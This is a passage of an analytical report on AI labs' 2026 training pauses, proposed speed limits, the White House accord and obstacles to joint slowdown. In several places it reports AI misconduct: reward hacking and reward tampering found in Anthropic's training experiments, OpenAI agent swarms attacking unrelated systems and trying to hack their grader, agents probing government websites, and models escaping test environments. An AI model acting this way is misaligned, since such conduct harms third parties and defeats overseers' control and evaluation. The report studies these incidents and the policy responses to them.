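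| Anthropic, November | Worry about recursive self-improvement | Use of a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Other uses of the model | 14 days for each model, as an experiment |

In August, OpenAI paused one stage of training on certain models for two weeks. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued (Fortune, 2026). Some headlines suggested a broader pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), for example, said in its standfirst that the company had "paused frontier training efforts".

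OpenAI also made some lasting changes. It now aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. This continuing cost will probably exceed the cost of investigating the July incident, which experts told Fortune had used between $4 million and $15 million of computing.

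The September halt was shorter but more extensive. OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. For 11 days, its researchers therefore could not use those models to build the next ones. Customers saw little difference, and the company held its annual developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September, during the halt.

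### Pauses that outsiders learned about late

OpenAI's September training halt lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, so the halt began on 20 September. OpenAI announced the halt about five days after it began, hours after saying it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on government websites over the summer. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected the two. In October OpenAI named the newer incident as the cause. It did not tell the public until 23 October that training had resumed, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

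By then OpenAI had used AI agents to test its defences and had fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Anthropic disclosed cases of restraint that apparently nobody outside the company had known about, including two from before the summer. In February it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn rewards without doing the task properly. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of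 the tasks in use.

That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented these transfers alongside the response to the summer's incidents, but Anthropic dates them to April. It says most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

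An Anthropic experiment suggests that the time spent on checking was useful. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that made cheating possible. In simulated scenarios, the model would do a good deal of harm to get a high score, and it tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not behave nearly as badly in the same simulations. Pausing to repair faulty tasks therefore probably makes a model safer. But the company designed and ran the experiment itself, and it acknowledges that cheating in training is only one cause of bad behaviour. It also found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks.

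A lab that holds back in secret can make its AI safer, but it can't reassure its rivals that way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a long race, firms hold back partly because each can see what the other is doing. A lab that reveals a pause only after it has ended therefore gives its rivals much less reason to hold back too.

### The work that went on

Companies barely slowed their release of new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, when it had planned to start pretraining their successor. OpenAI had slowed the release of Astra in August, but by December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the strongest models available to the public. The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and let anyone download it from November.

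Releases are a slow indicator, however. The models released in the autumn had begun training months earlier, so a pretraining delay in November would show up in 2027 at the earliest.

By mid-August, while OpenAI was slowing its training, its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $150,000 over a working year. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. A few days later, and within weeks of putting its largest planned run on hold, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports.

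OpenAI's lobbying is also in tension with its calls for caution. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

### What prompted the slowdowns

Incidents best explain the slowdowns from July to September. Each slowdown followed an incident within weeks, and OpenAI halted work again in September after a new one. Theorists who doubted that warning shots would work had expected people to get used to them or draw the wrong lesson. The companies did neither, but they drew a fairly narrow lesson. They spent most of the slowdowns working on containing and monitoring their models, spent some time on alignment, and then went back to training.

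OpenAI gave a test result, Astra's possible Critical rating, as one of its two reasons for slowing down in August. This is the best evidence so far that a frontier safety policy can affect training as well as release, although Axios reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the policy at the time.

The companies influenced each other mainly by disclosing incidents. Anthropic began the investigation that found its own July incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have found its incidents much later. It is less clear whether one company's pause led to the other's. Anthropic announced its pauses two weeks after OpenAI did, but they began soon after Anthropic's own incidents, so OpenAI may have influenced the announcement more than the decision to pause. Nolan thought the two companies were by then competing to look more attentive to safety, while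 trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

Amodei has tried to encourage that kind of competition for years. He calls it the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his strategy, but it describes a real way for scarce workers to influence companies they never join.

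Some people credited the staff statement for the pauses. After the companies disclosed them, Roon, a commentator who many believe works at OpenAI, wrote "Pacing the Frontier success story?" The timing doesn't show whether the statement or OpenAI's July incident led to the pauses, because OpenAI disclosed the incident only a week before the statement appeared, and both came before the August announcements. The statement didn't ask any company to stop, and there is no sign that staff threatened to leave if theirs carried on. Roon also hoped that next time the companies would act before anyone lost control of a model, which suggests that even Roon thought the incidents were a large part of why they paused.

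Coxon's resignation is a weak candidate too. Amodei published his call for an industry-wide slowdown four days later, but Anthropic had already promised on 31 August to say more on the subject in the coming weeks.

Politicians may have had some influence. On 10 August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, warning of consequences if they didn't act, and TechSpot asked how far this explained OpenAI's announcement on 18 August. OpenAI never said when its slowdown began, but its post describes the two-week pause as already done. If the pause was over by 18 August, it began by 4 August, before Sanders wrote.

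The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is the only good candidate for a change caused by argument. Amodei wrote that no incident lay behind it and that the company acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". But he had worked on AI's risks since at least 2016, and Williams and Freund record that in February 2026 his company was still arguing against slowing down on its own. By November the models had changed much more than the arguments, and two companies had watched their models get out of test environments. An argument Amodei already accepted seems to have moved him further once he could see evidence for it, as happened with Hinton and Bengio in 2023.

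Slowing down may also have become less of a competitive risk. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage on the forum LessWrong, where a reader, Roger Dearnaley, suggested two reasons. One was that American labs were less afraid of Chinese companies catching up, because they had made it harder for those companies to train models on the output of American ones. The other was that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn because of its safety problems. His explanation matches the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader with a longer lead can be more careful.

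### Whether it was enough

The argument for calling the delay real restraint is that Anthropic had reasons not to delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and new shareholders would normally want the next model sooner. The company also said it would wait longer if necessary.

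Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. That is equivalent to more than a quarter of the roughly 373 safety staff that Olson had counted at four labs earlier in the year. Because these people knew how to build frontier models, moving them should slow capabilities research a little as well as help safety research.

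The AI Futures Project thinks the delay gained very little time. Lifland reports that in the group's model, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. During the delay, researchers keep finding better methods, which they can use when the run begins in January, and they can keep improving existing models.

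The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model, though it looks modest by comparison. If Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait delays each new AI model's help in building the next, so the delays can add up. Anthropic could still use each new model for safety research straight away, which would give that research a two-week head start each time.

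Lifland welcomed the wait, but he would rather AI research and development paused as soon as possible, to allow time for an international agreement. His figures come from a model whose August version had badly underestimated how fast AI would accelerate research, so the difference between two days and five means little. The reasoning behind the figures is more reliable, because a company that delays one training run but continues its other work delays only part of its progress.

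Days of delay are also an incomplete measure. Amodei's main purpose was to better secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment before training began. Preventing a theft or a serious flaw would make those six weeks worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Outsiders can't judge whether the delay was worthwhile until they know what Anthropic fixed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts the strategy itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and so encourages others to join both races. He thinks the "top" Anthropic is aiming for is still "woefully inadequate". He grants that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, but says it doesn't always. Gizmodo was harsher, accusing both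 companies of paying lip service to global rules while continuing their own development.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, called the summer's pauses "a good first step". But he objected in an interview with Nolan that companies decided on them case by case, when people needed predictable slowing that outsiders could verify. The November delay has the same weakness. Anthropic slowed down in a close race, which it had not promised to do in its February policy, so nobody can count on the company to do it again.

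Others suspect that the delay suited the company. A lab has a limited number of chips to divide among pretraining, reinforcement learning on models it has already pretrained, and serving customers. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some new models and would have moved its chips to the next stage anyway. In that case, the "delay" would be a normal gap between two training runs.

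This explanation is hard to rule out for the November delay, because postponing a run that hasn't started leaves no half-trained model as evidence. It fits the earlier pauses less well. A company that only wanted to save computing would be unlikely to stop work already under way, or to add monitoring that uses a fifth as much computing as the activity it checks. Moving more than 100 people wouldn't free any chips either. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic's staff would know if the delay were fake and that one of them would probably say so, which is easier to believe after Coxon. Anthropic could go further by letting the outside evaluators who now work inside the company publish when it had planned to start the run and how it used its chips in the meantime.

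If the delay was real, Anthropic was willing to lose six weeks but not to stop. Amodei wrote that halting AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Dearnaley illustrated this reasoning with rough figures. If things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic leading and a 60% chance with somebody else leading, and Anthropic has an even chance of leading, the overall chance is 70%. If a delay raised the 80% to 84%, it would be worthwhile as long as Anthropic's chance of leading stayed above about 42%, so a short delay might be justified even if a long one would not be.

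The answer depends heavily on the assumption that Anthropic is the more careful company. People at a rival lab could make the same calculation with their own company in Anthropic's place, and they would also conclude that they could spare only a few weeks.

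## Attempts at a joint slowdown and the obstacles to it

If each lab believes it can slow down for only a few weeks by itself, a longer slowdown has to be joint. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading American labs made several proposals for one. By early December they had signed one agreement, which did not limit how fast any lab could develop AI.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, he was alarmed by an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of the company's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. The incident hurt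 nobody and cost little, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps, which didn't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its promises. Banks already work alongside resident supervisors in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
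2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported the pause that thousands of people asked for in 2023. He said the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone much or act on their own, so studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology with "experiments on bacteria". Now that models misbehave in instructive ways, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

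This is a fair point about alignment research, but a slowdown also needs ways to measure progress, legal permission and diplomacy. Work on those could have started before dangerous models existed. If the labs had begun in 2023, they might not have been arguing about what to measure in December 2026.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the idea of slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objected. In the race models described earlier, one unconvinced competitor can be enough to keep the others from being careful, so his objection mattered more than the support of any one of the others.

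### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Zuckerberg did sign something. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as President Trump, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Their two-page accord asks companies that train frontier models to set up four layers of control:

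- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from breaking into other people's systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor who checks them again
- a committee of independent board members who receive all the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

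None of the four layers restricts how capable a model may become or how quickly, so Zuckerberg could sign without dropping his objection. An auditor under the accord would check whether a company's controls work as the company intends, which is useful, but not whether anyone should be building the model yet. The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

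Amodei has been more positive and counts the accord as support for steps like his embedded evaluators. The promise of regular meetings has also been of some use. When OpenAI proposed a shared limit in November, Altman presented it as a way to carry out what the companies had agreed to at the White House.

### A waiting period and a moving limit

On 30 November both companies went further. In his second essay, which announced Anthropic's six-week training delay, Amodei outlined a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The law would also include a speed limit on AI-driven AI research and a power to control the pace of frontier development more generally. The government could block a model before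 its release or even its internal use.

The speed limit is the most original part. A company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, though it could still sell the model or use it for other things. Amodei argues for a waiting period because AI-driven research comes in degrees. Labs have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, and a law that banned all of that would be absurd. A waiting period would let such work continue while giving people time to study each new model before companies use it to develop the next one.

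Lifland reports that, by the AI Futures Project's estimate, starting the rule in January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The delays would be fairly short because researchers would keep working with the older models while they waited.

The estimate also assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the full wait, instead of with the one just before it.

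Lifland supports the government's power to block models, although he expects endless disputes over particular decisions because nobody can yet measure these risks well. He prefers government control to letting companies judge the dangers of their own products.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. It also said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right if each company judges its own safeguards, since the labs' safety policies already let them do that. If someone else decides, the limits would still constrain companies, much as a new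 drug can't reach patients until a regulator approves it.

### How to measure the pace

Labs cannot keep to an agreed limit on the pace of AI development without a way to measure that pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed that labs compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

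Suppose a model predicts three words in a row, and gives the word that actually comes next a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by that, which is 4, so on average the model was as unsure as someone guessing among four equally likely words. A model that gave the right word a probability of 1/2 each time would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

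Pachocki argued that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a program to predict a huge amount of data. If so, how well the program predicts is the best single sign of how much intelligence there is to harness. He wanted labs to adopt common limits based on loss (a measure of prediction error) and other measurements, and not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He also published OpenAI's figures, accepting that this would show competitors where the company stood.

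OpenAI tested 13 models on a sample of its internal code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A limit set 0.1 below the current best model's loss would have taken four and a half years to reach at the old rate, but would take less than eight months at the new one.

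The acceleration may be partly an illusion. The sample was small, and Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. But METR's study of Anthropic also found faster progress, using quite different methods, which makes it harder to attribute OpenAI's curve to a quirk of its data.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in return, along with three objections, including that loss measures only pretraining and not what a model learns from reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports his scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's own measure of overall capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss.

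| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of the progress made in that time.

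Kaplan also objects that companies could respond to a limit by changing their training in ways that made the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Or they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the artificial settings in which models practise tasks, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to its recent incidents.

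Comparing companies is also difficult, because models read text in fragments and each company divides it differently. Suppose one model reads "cat" as a single fragment and gives it a probability of 1/8, while another reads it as three letters and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both predict the word equally well, but their perplexities are 8 and 2. Labs could fix this fairly easily by measuring perplexity per letter instead of per fragment and testing on the same text.

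A harder problem is that nobody knows which abilities appear at which level. Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's chart. Labs could therefore agree on a limit without knowing whether the dangerous abilities lay above or below it.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than they seem to. Pachocki never proposed relying on loss alone, and Kaplan would keep it and add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Loss also has an advantage over computing power, which regulators have often used as a rough guide. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rule that began at 10^26 would have missed them, while a limit on loss would at least have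 captured the improvement in pretraining. On-site evaluators would also make the cheating that Kaplan fears harder, because they could ask why a company had suddenly changed its training in a way that made the loss worse.

### Competition

A company that slows down loses sales as well as prestige. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. A company losing that much depends on investors who expect it to grow quickly. Anthropic's new shareholders probably expect the same.

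Anthropic's choices give a rough idea of how much competition matters. The waiting period Amodei recommends for everyone is four to six times as long as the 14 days his company has adopted by itself. Labs lead by only a few months, so one that waited 90 days alone could fall behind within one or two model releases.

The usual reply is that a joint slowdown hurts a lab much less than slowing down alone. If every lab waits, customers have no better model to switch to, and no lab falls behind the others. The labs might even save money, since training is expensive and they do it partly to keep up with each other. Coordination helps less if investors have paid for growth that only much better models can deliver.

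Competition also hinders outside checks on AI developers. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's study to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that METR could not examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

The company has a point, because the facts that best prove a lab is speeding up are often the ones that would help a rival do the same. A summary number such as loss avoids much of this problem because it shows a lab's progress without revealing its methods, which may be the best reason to base an agreement on it. Pachocki's disclosure also prompted one from Anthropic within two weeks, after critics had complained that Anthropic was sharing less than OpenAI.

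### Antitrust law

American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to hold back better products looks a lot like such an agreement. Amodei wrote only that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

A safety motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the Court said it could not excuse a restraint on the grounds that competition itself is harmful. The government also has reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the case without a trial. An agreement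 between AI companies to slow down for safety could likewise hide an agreement to spend less and charge more.

The law still allows each company to decide by itself to slow down and to say so publicly. Rivals may also share safety research and set technical standards, within limits, and may jointly ask Congress for a law that would bind them all. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that labs would adopt individually. That is legally safer than signing a contract, but a court could still infer an agreement if the labs had first settled the limit among themselves. Holding the talks at the White House would not protect them either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials' tacit approval of a scheme by oil companies gave the companies no immunity.

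Congress could solve the antitrust problem by granting the labs an exemption, or by setting the limits itself, in which case the labs would be obeying a law rather than making a deal. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private agreement but a minor one to government action, which makes the labs depend on politicians.

### American politics

Trump's position shifted back and forth throughout the autumn. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Fifteen days later, he hosted the signing of the accord. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In October, Trump announced a government task force on the subject. In early November, he told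 reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

These statements are compatible if Trump accepts caution that companies choose for themselves but rejects caution that the government enforces. If so, the waiting period has little chance of becoming federal law while he is president, since he could veto it. But Trump went from saying "hoax" to signing the accord in 15 days, so he might change his mind again, particularly after a worse incident. The accord also mentions turning its measures into law.

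States can act in the meantime, and some already have, though no state can negotiate with another country. Companies have often wanted a federal law that would override state rules. Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in the essay, strongly agreed on both points.

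### China

American officials most often cite the fear of falling behind China as their reason for not slowing down. The two governments began to talk about AI in 2026. After a state visit in September, they set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. According to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, and China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither side described a limit on how fast anyone could develop AI.

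Even governments willing to slow down would have to check on each other. Large data centres are hard to hide, but Kaplan's disclosure about training suggests that a frontier model may need less computing than outsiders had assumed, so a smaller, less visible site might be enough. The waiting period would be even harder to check because it governs what a company does with a model inside its own systems, and satellite images can't show whether agents are writing a customer's software or designing the next model. Each country would need inspectors with access to the other's labs, and neither has offered that access.

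A treaty would therefore probably have to begin with something physical. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could count chips and meter electricity without reading anybody's code. They would still have to distinguish research from ordinary use, since the same chips can serve both.

Amodei argues that the United States doesn't have to wait for a treaty. He believes the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can stay ahead by restricting exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees and also supports the three bills that Amodei endorsed for that purpose. The restrictions may make it harder to convince China that a joint slowdown is fair, because they are meant to hold China back. They may also give China a reason to negotiate, but nobody has tested either idea.

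### Open-weight models

The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones. If the gap were six months and the frontier labs paused for that long while these companies kept working, people would be able to download models as capable as the best closed ones, without the closed labs' safeguards. Nobody can recall a model after people have copied it, or enforce a pause on individuals who run it at home.

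Open-weight models also make Kaplan's first objection more serious. A company could release a model that stayed within a limit on loss, and others could then train it further with reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover.

Slowing the frontier labs would also slow their followers, though not by as much, because followers train partly on the output of the leading models and copy methods that others have shown to work. They also need advanced chips. The existence of followers is in one way an argument for pacing. Anyone may be able to do within the year what the frontier labs can do today, so a delay at the frontier gives everyone longer to repair software and prepare for attacks before the same abilities become freely available. This holds for a slowdown of months, but one of many years would have to include the followers, and therefore China.

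### How much slowing is enough

Whether the labs need China's agreement depends on how long the safety work will take. Amodei, who opposes stopping altogether, thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and hopes for a year or two of extra time. Lifland notes that Amodei says little about international coordination in his November essay, and takes this to mean he thinks slowing down at home could be enough.

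The AI Futures Project thinks the safety work will take many years, and the American lead over China is far shorter. The group therefore wants an early pause in AI research and development partly to show China that the United States is serious, while American negotiators try very hard for a deal. The group would have the United States resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

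Both sides would go slowly, keep ahead of China and talk to it, but they differ on what to do first. A full pause would forgo benefits and risk the American lead for little extra safety if Amodei is right that a year or two is enough to solve alignment. If Lifland is right, Amodei's plan would use up the lead and produce a machine that nobody knows how to control. Given how little anyone knows about how long alignment will take, it seems unwise to rely on the shorter estimate. Negotiations with China would be worth starting under either estimate.

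Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible also deserves some suspicion. A pause is infeasible partly because the people who run the leading labs won't support one, and he is among the most influential of them.

### Hype, capture and hypocrisy

Many people think the labs' talk of slowing down serves the labs' own interests. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared Altman's November statement to a headline in a satirical newspaper: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Amodei acknowledges that people have also accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning that it seeks rules that would hold back smaller rivals.

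Suspicion also comes from people who take the danger seriously. Kahn reports that AI safety experts roundly criticised Anthropic for restricting what METR could see and publish, and that many now regard the company as reckless. They complain that it does too little about the danger, while the other critics think it exaggerates it. A company could do both if it used real fears to win trust and then carried on as before.

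Altman could reply to Landymore, with some truth, that he can't slow the whole industry by slowing OpenAI. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI should wait for a joint limit before adopting even a modest one of its own, like Anthropic's 14 days.

The charge of regulatory capture is easier to check, because a company that wanted protection would probably seek immunity from lawsuits and a single federal law that overrode stricter state ones. In his November outline, Amodei rejects the first and mostly rejects the second. Compulsory testing and resident evaluators would cost a small company relatively more than a large one, but his rules are meant for frontier labs, and few small companies can afford to train a frontier model. The waiting period would most set back whichever lab gains the most from using its own models in research, which may well be Anthropic if METR's estimates are right.
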